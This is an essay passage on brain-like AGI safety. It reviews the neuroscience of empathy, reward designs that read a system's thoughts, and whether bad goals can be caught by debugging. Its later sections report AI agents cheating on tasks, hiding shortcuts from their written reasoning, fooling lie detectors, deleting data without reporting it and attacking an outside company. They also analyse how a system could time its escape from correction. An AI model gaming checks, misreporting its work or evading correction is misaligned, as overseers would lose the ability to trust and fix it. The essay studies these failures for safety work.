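The same hardware might run one system up to 126 times faster instead of running 126 copies. LLMs already write faster than anyone can type. Whether a brain-like system could also be sped up depends on its algorithm, because some steps have to wait for others and chips have to exchange data between steps. The outside world also limits what speed can achieve. If a tenth of a project is spent waiting for physical experiments, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only about nine times faster.

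The benefit of making a brain-like system larger is less certain. The birth canal and the body's energy supply limit the size of a human brain, but a computer can use more chips. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that, with enough data and training, the prediction error of their language models fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of adjustable connections, so a network ten times as large had about 16% less error. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a brain-like system, or how much more inventive a given improvement would make it. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans can do far more, but the two species also differ in other ways, including language and culture.

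Shared learning might add the most, because people can pass on what they know only slowly, by talking and writing. Developers already train networks by giving different data to many copies, averaging the changes each would make, and applying the average to all of them. Each copy then learns from the data given to the others. This works because the copies stay identical. If one copy spent a year practising medicine and another spent it designing engines, their connections would diverge, and averaging them might damage both. Engineers can merge models that started from the same network and have diverged only a little. Merging copies that had learned different professions would probably require something like a solution to catastrophic forgetting, which researchers are still looking for.

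Byrnes pictures superintelligence as a million enlarged, very fast copies of von Neumann that share their thoughts directly. Without the extra size and speed, a million copies would need 10²⁰ operations a second at his upper limit for the brain (10¹⁴ each), or 250,000 of the chips in the training example. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need 2.5 million chips. A single very large data centre could run the copies at the lower figure, but only if memory and scattered activity don't greatly increase the number of chips needed.

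## Where human concern for others comes from and whether it can be programmed

Neuroscientists and psychologists still dispute whether human kindness comes from innate social rewards or from general learning and culture. The premise about indifference depends heavily on the answer.

### Social drives in the rodent hypothalamus

Rodents provide the most direct evidence of innate social drives because experimenters can switch small groups of their neurons on and off. Much of this evidence comes from studies of the hypothalamus, which Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem.

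Parenting depends on the medial preoptic area, near the front of the hypothalamus. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells there that contain the signalling molecule galanin and become active when mice look after pups. Killing these cells severely impaired parenting in both sexes, as the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (2024) recounts. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but activating the cells with light suppressed the attacks. Damage to the same area also ends maternal care in rats, without obvious harm to their movement or senses. According to *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (2026), researchers have found the same in mice, sheep and marmosets, which are primates.

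A nearby region drives aggression. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues activated cells there in male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2016 Lin's group let males perform a task to gain access to a weaker male they could attack. Some learned the task quickly, and silencing the region made them less keen to perform it. The chance to fight taught the mice a new behaviour, as a reward would, which suggests that the region does more than trigger a reflex.

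The need for company seems to work somewhat like hunger. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025) describes two groups of preoptic cells in mice. One group is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek contact. The other is active when the mouse rejoins others and signals that it has had enough. Being with others satisfied the mice only if they could touch, and some strains were much more sensitive to isolation than others.

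Two studies from 2026 examine something closer to concern for others. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that the circuits mice use to care for pups also drive them to comfort distressed adults. Mice that were more attentive parents groomed stressed adults more, and the researchers could increase or reduce this grooming by manipulating the medial preoptic area. According to Peking University's summary, parenting and comforting use some of the same cells and the same pathway to the brain's dopamine system.

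In October 2026, Geng, Wang and colleagues traced how distress at a cagemate's pain might turn into care (*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*). The hypothalamus released the hormone vasopressin into part of the amygdala, where it excited cells that connect to the dopamine system. The mice then groomed their cagemates and licked their injuries. Caring seems to have been rewarding in itself, since the mice kept returning to it. A commentary, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, notes that a stress hormone fell in both the mice giving care and those receiving it.

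A mouse that grooms a distressed neighbour may want the neighbour to feel better, or may only want the alarming signals to stop. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that critics have raised this doubt about rodent helping in general. Innate social drives also do not always produce kindness. According to a 2026 review, *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, activating one pathway into the preoptic area makes even mouse fathers more likely to kill pups. Circumstances also affect how male African striped mice treat pups. Males that lived alone after weaning cared for pups more, while males in crowded groups killed them more often (*Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour*).

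The rodent work is strong evidence that evolution can build social rewards into the hypothalamus. It is much weaker evidence about human morality, which includes duties to strangers, to people not yet born and to principles that a mouse can't represent.

### Twins, adoptees and neglected children

Evidence about innate differences between people comes largely from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest calculation,

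heritability = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for fraternal twins)

where *r* is the correlation between twins on some trait. If *r* were 0.70 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.66, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales to study callousness, meaning a lack of guilt and empathy. They attributed 67% of the gap between the most callous children and the average to genes, and found no effect of growing up in the same home. Serious behaviour problems were 81% heritable in children who were also callous and 30% heritable in those who were not.

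This fits Byrnes's view that personality differences within a culture mostly reflect differences in the strength of innate drives. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), he adds that a disposition may still develop through childhood experience. A child prone to social trauma will probably find something traumatic in any ordinary family.

But a heritable trait doesn't need its own innate circuit. Even if concern were entirely learned, genes that made an infant pay less attention to faces might make it care less about other people, because it would learn less about their feelings. Low heritability doesn't rule out an innate trait either. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but differences in the number of legs come mostly from accidents, so the heritability is low. Viding's results therefore explain why some English children are more callous than others, but not why most children care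 about anyone.

Adoption studies can separate genes from upbringing more directly. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous at 27 months. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother praised and encouraged the child a lot.

Severe neglect seems to have larger effects. Researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions to either foster care or the usual care, which often meant staying in the institution. When the children were about 12, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues found more callous traits among those who had lived in institutions than among other Romanian children. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer such traits than boys assigned to the usual care, but there was no such difference among girls. Because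 the assignment was random, better care probably caused the difference among the boys. The trial can't show whether care creates concern for others or allows an innate capacity for it to develop. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, accepts Darwin's view that the moral sense grew out of parental and social instincts, but thinks changes in how people raise children may be altering it.

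### What culture supplies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran it in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer in each society ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues compared children's choices about sharing in six societies. When sharing meant giving something up, young children behaved much alike everywhere, but in middle childhood they became more like the adults around them.

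People learn much of what counts as fair, but they may still have an innate motive to follow whatever rules they find. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't. Byrnes thinks a general desire for approval can explain the same behavior. One of his readers objected that this explains why people keep up a custom of punishing rule-breakers but not how the custom began. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that anger shows what a person cares about, so someone who wants to impress an admirer of honesty can get angry at liars.

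An experiment on rats shows how an innate motive and learning might combine. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed trapped strangers from a familiar strain but not from an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not rats of their own. If an AGI's concern worked like this, its designers would have to give it the drive to help and also control whom it came to regard as familiar.

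The evidence makes it unlikely that human concern for others comes from general learning alone. The preoptic findings extend to a primate, and callousness varies with genes even in children not raised by their biological parents. But nobody has identified an innate human reward for another person's happiness, so Byrnes's claim that all compassion rests on such rewards remains a hypothesis.

### How an innate circuit could react to someone else's feelings

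If the steering subsystem contains a rule that makes a friend's happiness rewarding, the genome can't specify in advance which patterns in the cortex will mean that a friend is happy, just as it can't for the concept "sandwich". Byrnes gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute. Hearing the same about Fang might produce a very different reaction, yet the two thoughts would look much alike to a circuit that can't interpret them.

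Byrnes needs to explain why sympathy doesn't fade, because ordinary learning would weaken it. A child who has stubbed a toe may flinch when someone else stubs theirs, because the two events are similar. But the child's own toe doesn't hurt, so a learning system would treat the flinch as an error. If the child at first expected a pain of 10, and each sighting removed a tenth of the remaining error, the expected pain would fall to about 1.2 after 20 sightings.

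He proposes one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), using the example of an encounter with a woman called Zoe.

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. They switch on a signal that amounts to "thinking of a person".
2. Learned predictors discover which thoughts usually accompany that signal. After that, merely thinking about Zoe can switch it on.
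3. The brain controls when each predictor learns. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brain forces attention onto the spider before the predictor learns anything. The person comes to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift.
4. Another predictor learns what pleasure or stress is like from the person's own feelings. When the "person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any idea of a feeling that is active in the cortex at that moment is then probably about Zoe. The predictor reads it in the usual way but doesn't learn from it, so the brain never corrects the "error" of responding to Zoe's feelings.
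5. The steering subsystem now has two signals it understands, "person" and "pleasure". When both are on, it can conclude that another person seems pleased, and it can issue a reward.

Two further signals determine how large the reward is and whether it is positive or negative. One records whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy. The other is the jolt of bodily arousal that the person causes, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how much the encounter matters. In rough form,

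reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

In Byrnes's account, compassion and spite come from the same circuit. Suppose Zoe gets bad news, with an apparent pleasure of −5. If she is a friend (friendliness 0.8) and important (arousal 2), an observer's reward is 2 × 0.8 × (−5) = −8, and her distress is painful to see. If she is a friend but the arousal she causes is only 0.25, the reward is −1. If she is important but an enemy (friendliness −0.8), the reward is +8, and her distress is pleasant to see.

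### One circuit for sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025) and its sequel, Byrnes argues that the circuit also produces the desire for approval. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Your brain therefore often gets its reward, called approval reward, when someone is pleased with you. The same circuit produces sympathy reward when the person is happy or unhappy about something else.

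The predictors also respond to thoughts, so people can get a little approval reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and he thinks this is how approval reward leads to pride. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can feel proud of wearing them even when alone.

The theory also offers an explanation of sociopathy. If a person's arousal is always low, sympathy and approval are both weak, while hunger and other drives that don't depend on arousal stay normal. When a reader asked in the comments on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* why sociopaths often still seek status, Byrnes answered that many of them want dominance, which he attributes to a separate drive to make others afraid.

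Another reader described having almost no empathic concern but a very strong need for other people's approval. Byrnes suggested that this reader might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have found others' suffering so painful that shutting it out became a habit. Either could be true, but a theory that attributes missing sympathy to too little arousal in some people and too much in others is hard to test against individual cases.

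Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about how people read others' feelings, and much less sure of the circuit for compassion and spite. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. He suggests starting with an innate face detector and examining the cell groups it connects to, and he expects a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain within years.

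The mouse study by Geng and colleagues suggests that part of his account may need revision. He observes that people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they knew of it. Sympathy alone would only return them to how they felt before, so he attributes the extra pleasure to approval. Mice presumably don't take pride in being kind, but caring for a cagemate seems to reward them. If the same is true of people, the act of caring may itself be rewarding.

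### Rival accounts of empathy

In 2002 Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed that paying attention to someone's state automatically activates the observer's own memories and bodily responses for that state. On this view, empathy follows from how brains represent actions and feelings, and an AGI that used the same concepts for itself and others might develop some empathy without having it programmed in. Byrnes's stubbed-toe objection is that learning should remove any reaction that makes false predictions. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* thought such reactions might survive because the concepts behind them are useful elsewhere. For example, a computer security expert may need professional knowledge to see that a stranger is about to suffer. If the expert's brain discarded that knowledge to avoid the unpleasant feeling, the expert would also lose the income it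 brings. The expert will therefore probably keep the knowledge, but the brain could still learn that the stranger's loss doesn't hurt the expert.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, gives learning a larger role. In 2018 she argued that people acquire the automatic part of empathy through association. Parents often imitate a baby's expressions, so the baby sees a sad face while feeling sad, and later the face alone makes the baby somewhat sad. An AGI could learn the same association if it had feelings and somebody mirrored them. But sharing another person's sadness doesn't necessarily make someone want to help, and they may leave the room instead.

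Preston suggested in 2013 that the desire to help comes from parental care, which evolved to respond to helpless and distressed infants and can extend to other people in a similar condition. Sun, Hong and colleagues support this with their finding that the same circuits were at work when mice looked after pups and when they comforted adults. Parental care would also give engineers a different model to copy. But parents often overrule what a child wants for the child's own good, so an AGI with a strong parental drive might protect people without respecting their choices.

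### Rewards that depend on what a system is thinking

Byrnes wants to use rewards of this general kind in AGI because a behaviourist reward can't penalise a theft that nobody notices. The difference is easy to write down:

behaviourist reward = *f*(actions, results)

thought-dependent reward = *f*(actions, results) + λ × *g*(thoughts)

Here *g* is a program that reads the system's internal activity, and λ sets how much its output counts. If *g* could detect the belief that someone is suffering, the system would lose reward as soon as it believed that its plan was hurting people, even if nobody else found out.

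*Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone to learn of it, and give his wife a small bubble tea. Byrnes says he wouldn't press it because the thought of the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant, however far away they are. An AI with a behaviourist reward would have nothing comparable to stop it. Byrnes first thought the human brain produced this reaction by pausing some of its learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated the connection, because pausing alone produces things like phobias, and what matters is that the reward responds to the right belief.

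To build *g*, programmers would have to find the system's concepts of human feelings among its unlabelled patterns. If the system had human-like emotions of its own, the programmers could use those to identify the concepts, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. He leans towards a second method, in which the system would watch many videos of people and the programmers would then search its network for patterns that track joy or pain. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could detect when the system was dealing with a person, and conversations could supply the approval.

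Designers could choose whose approval a system wants, but they would have little control over how it gets that approval. If it wants the approval of a man called Hugh, it may learn only to seem honest, because Hugh sometimes approves when it isn't being honest. Byrnes prefers to start from something the system enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine enthusiasts and to become proud of being one. Similarly, Byrnes hopes that a system with an innate dislike of confusion would come to take pride in explaining things clearly and honestly. He admits that the plan sounds convoluted and that he is still unsure of the mechanism.

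### Why a system might distort the signal

A system rewarded for its thoughts has a reason to manage them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that when a friend's suffering is painful to think about, a person can help the friend or think about something else. The person can also decide that the friend is an enemy, doesn't matter much, or is doing fine.

Looking away from someone's pain often takes less effort than helping. Suppose the thought of a friend's pain causes a person 5 units of discomfort, and helping would remove it but take effort that feels as bad as 3 units. Helping leaves the person 2 units better off than doing nothing, but looking away takes no effort and leaves them 5 units better off. For the person to help, some other motive worth more than 3 units must therefore count against looking away. Byrnes suggests approval, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate,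 along with anxious attention that is hard to redirect.

In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people do look away. They had 44 students watch a woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Some had to watch only two of the ten rounds, so they could escape the sight easily, while others had to watch all ten. The researchers also told some students that Elaine was very like them, which was meant to increase their sympathy. The shares who volunteered were:

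| | Easy to escape | Hard to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them mostly left when they could, as they would if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. Those who thought she was similar usually helped whether or not they could leave. This suggests that human concern is more than a wish to stop feeling bad, though each figure comes from only 11 students, and those who helped may also have wanted to avoid guilt. An engineer who copied only the unpleasantness of others' pain might get the behaviour in the top row.

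A powerful system would have more ways to avoid the signal than a student does. It could keep its attention on harmless details of a plan, or leave the harmful step to another program without checking how it was done. It might also develop new concepts that *g* could not read. According to Byrnes, if designers keep retraining *g* on new examples, a capable system will eventually find situations in which their labels are wrong. If they stop, *g* will have the same problem as LeCun's fixed cost module, because the system's concepts will keep changing. He finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continued retraining, partly because human values are already in that position.

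### Experiments with such rewards

Curiosity is the best-tested reward that depends on a system's internal state. In a common version, a system earns reward when it fails to predict what happens next. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities put such a system in a maze with a television whose channel it could change at random. The system became much slower at finding its way through the maze, because the unpredictable screen gave it a constant source of reward unrelated to what the designers wanted.

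The closest test of a reward for honest thoughts used language models. In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained models using a lie detector that read their internal activity. With one common reinforcement learning method, some models learned to fool the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The result is encouraging for accurate detectors, but the penalty would be less useful for a brain-like AGI, which would have no human-like behaviour to stay close to.

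Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar problem in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Written reasoning is easier to change than a network's internal activity, so this result is weaker evidence about *g*.

In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried something closer to empathy. They trained language models to have similar internal activity when reasoning about themselves and about others, and tested whether a model would mislead a burglar who asked where the valuables were. In one small model, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. But a model could stop deceiving in this test without caring about anyone, and these models had already learned from human writing. None of these experiments tested whether a system that learned from scratch through reward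 would come to care about people.

### Reward function design as a field

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make it excellent at losing. He sees the same neglect in the part of neuroscience that informs AI, where most researchers study how the cortex learns and few study the drives that train it. Asterisk's essay similarly calls training signals the least explored of modern AI's three main ingredients, the others being network designs and learning rules.

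The field can build on earlier work. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto used a computer search to find the rewards that made a simulated animal most successful. They measured success only by how long the animal avoided hunger, but it had to drink before it could eat, and the best rewards also took thirst into account. Other researchers have studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. When a reader asked how inverse reinforcement learning related to his proposal, Byrnes said the new field should include it, along with curiosity and other known techniques.

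Some researchers would rather not design rewards by hand. *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper, argues that hand-made rewards hold reinforcement learning back, as hand-coded knowledge once held back other parts of AI. If developers follow this approach, machines will choose the rewards, but someone will still have to decide what makes one reward better than another. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubted that any single number could be safe for a very capable system to maximise, however cleverly people designed it. Byrnes partly addresses this objection by basing rewards on thoughts as well as results, but the system would still be maximising a number and could look for errors in how *g* reads its thoughts.

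Byrnes writes in his 2026 notes that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all", only rough ideas for some motives that he thinks could probably work. To copy human motives, he would want a detailed model of human emotions, which doesn't exist. He plans to look to personality research for clues about how strong each drive should be. People with broadly the same drives turn out very differently, and he hopes to learn which differences in strength make some of them honest and considerate.

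## Whether dangerous goals would be noticed and corrected in time

Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI care about people, so the first such systems may well have goals that nobody intended. That could be acceptable if developers noticed and fixed each bad goal before the system could do serious harm. They already routinely correct reinforcement learning agents this way.

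### The debugging loop

Developers train an agent, and if it does something they didn't want, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and train it again. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". Readers of the resulting papers mostly see the version that worked. Byrnes thinks the loop explains how researchers can publish thousands of impressive results even though rewards so often go wrong.

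He doesn't think more careful rewards would make the loop unnecessary. People use reinforcement learning to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and those can include loopholes. If an engineer asks for a program with no memory leaks, an ingenious rewrite and an empty file both meet the request, but the engineer would only be happy with the rewrite.

The best-known loophole comes from a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had rewarded with the game's score. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.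 Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent was an excellent racer, though anyone who watched the screen could see the fault.

Goal misgeneralisation can be harder to spot, because the agent may behave perfectly throughout training. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed this in 2022 with *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

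The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor the first goal over the second. When the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the fault became much less common. Moving it in 2% of 100,000 levels, for example, would give 2,000 levels on which the two goals led to different places. The debugging loop worked well here, but the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate.

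In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents slightly mistaken rewards in several simulated environments and varied how capable the agents were. More capable agents often earned more reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation, the agent drove a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks merged normally. Above a certain network size, the agent stopped on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars behind it stuck. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have missed this problem.

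### Why the loop might stop working

Byrnes expects the loop of noticing and correcting dangerous goals to work for some time and then fail catastrophically. He argues that good planning includes anticipating obstacles, as when someone who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed brings a packed lunch. Likewise, a system that expects its programmers to switch it off or edit it will plan around that, and its best plan may be one in which the programmers never realise that anything is wrong.

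Until that point, he thinks, companies could produce better and better demonstrations and larger profits without making any progress on alignment. If so, a long record of successful corrections would be weak evidence that the first system able to foresee being corrected could also be corrected.

The system would have a reason to avoid correction whatever its long-term goal was, because of instrumental convergence. But it would protect a wrong goal only if it acquired that goal before it could foresee correction, and only if the goal extended beyond its current task. If developers gave it the right goal before then, its foresight would help them, because it would want to keep that goal.

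A system with a bad goal might also act early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting what it wants if it acts openly now, and a 60% chance if it behaves well until it is more capable and its goal survives until then. If the goal has an 80% chance of surviving, waiting succeeds 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so waiting is better. If developers retrain their systems so often that the goal has only a 10% chance of surviving, waiting succeeds 6% of the time, and acting early is better. Frequent retraining could therefore expose faults while a system was still likely to fail. It would help less if the system expected its successors to have the same goal, because the goal would then survive even if the system didn't.

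OpenAI has reported an early form of this foresight in an internal model, which sometimes considered during reinforcement learning how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some examples it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward. A model that can work out what training will reinforce has one of the abilities that Byrnes's argument requires, even if its requests look cooperative.

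### Cheating in current models

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning on LLMs than they did when Byrnes first published his series, and cheating has become a common problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's results over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

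*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the gap between models is wide enough to suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating they know how to recognise.

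Such tests are much less informative about rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

How much cheating testers find also depends on how they look for it. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a closer audit of 22 models that found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large suggests the earlier audits missed a lot of cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models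 still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

Asking the models isn't a reliable check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable. He plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives trustworthy counts, but only for the planted loopholes.

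Debugging apparently worked on a very capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The low score doesn't establish whether the newer model has different goals or has only become better at recognising a test, though the first explanation is simpler.

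In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that they were trying to find out how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. The agents' aim was petty, and people did discover the attack, but only after it had harmed an outside company.

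### When correction hides the fault

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a shortcut often appears in that reasoning before the model takes it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened this warning when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning.

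Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that included an accidental penalty and wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

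If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took about 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Of these, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. So the developers had more cheating to find and less written evidence of it. This is roughly what Byrnes expects when developers penalize the visible signs of a fault, although the model need not have intended to hide anything, since the penalty could have had this effect just by making certain words less likely.

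Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a related effect when they used openly available models to repeat an Anthropic experiment on cheating. They report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the models consistently learned to cheat. When they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still cheated but wrote reasoning in which they appeared to be solving the problem honestly. The same penalty had helped keep models honest in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, so its effect seems to depend on the rest of the training.

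In the Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In the repetition, this happened on some tests but not consistently. If small faults usually lead to large ones, cheating on a programming task is an early warning of worse behavior, but if they don't, developers could eliminate the small faults and learn little about the large ones.

Correcting one agent may also leave the fault in others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent could see a shared record of its teammates' work. With an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen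 an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to brain-like AGI. An LLM that sees an example tends to continue in the same style, whereas a brain-like system would copy a trick only if it seemed worthwhile, so seeing a cheat rejected might discourage it from cheating. It also might not write out its reasoning, and developers would then lose the warning this reasoning provides, which Google's penalty weakened. The LLM results do fit Byrnes's view that training for success encourages cheating, even in systems that began by imitating people.

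### Systems that change after the test

An LLM's connections stay the same after a safety test until its developer changes them, though the model may later encounter situations that the test didn't cover. A brain-like AGI would keep changing its connections as it worked. *Foom & Doom 2* compares this to the growth of science, in which people come up with ideas, keep the ones that seem right and build on them. After months of this, the system would be somewhat different from the one its developers had tested, and there would be no new release to prompt them to test it again.

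An AGI's goals could change even if its reward function didn't. Suppose a system has learned to value giving its owner what she wants. At first it treats her wants as facts to discover, but later it realises that they depend partly on what it tells her. "What she wants" could now mean what she wants today or what she would want after a long talk with the system, and the second is much easier to satisfy. Tests run before the system realised this couldn't show which meaning it would adopt, because it hadn't yet distinguished them.

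Even a small risk of this kind adds up. If each month of learning had an independent 2% chance of changing a system's goals for the worse, the chance of no such change in three years would be 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. If 1,000 copies were given different jobs, about 20 would have changed after one month. Their developers would have to test every copy separately, whereas copies of an LLM all have the same connections.

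Continual learning can also repair mistakes, as it did for the household robot that hid its residents' passports. If Byrnes is right that a system's lasting goals depend mostly on its reward function, continual learning makes a good reward function more valuable. It also makes it harder to detect a bad one with a single test.

### Looking inside

Developers might not have to rely on behaviour if they could read a system's goals directly. Interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent and do, has made some progress with the kind of fault found in *CoinRun*. The 2022 study also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top right corner. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues examined a network trained this way and found parts that tracked the cheese. They could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity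 in those parts.

Byrnes supports such research as one part of a plan, but he met a number of people who thought it would solve the whole problem. In his 2026 summary he gives four reasons to doubt this. Some of what a system knows may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if people can understand any one item, there may be millions, and a million items at an hour each would take about 500 years of full-time work. The system would also keep learning, so the developers would have to keep pausing it to look again. A developer that did so could lose to a less careful competitor that let its system run at full speed.

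Byrnes thinks all four problems would remain even if a brain-like AGI were easier to interpret than an LLM, as some researchers hope.

Looking for only a few things may solve the second problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that LLMs show a clear internal signal when they cheat. The company built small detectors that pick up this signal while a model is working, and says they are efficient enough to use at scale. This is good evidence that interpretability doesn't have to be slow and exhaustive, because with such detectors nobody has to understand millions of items or stop the system to examine it.

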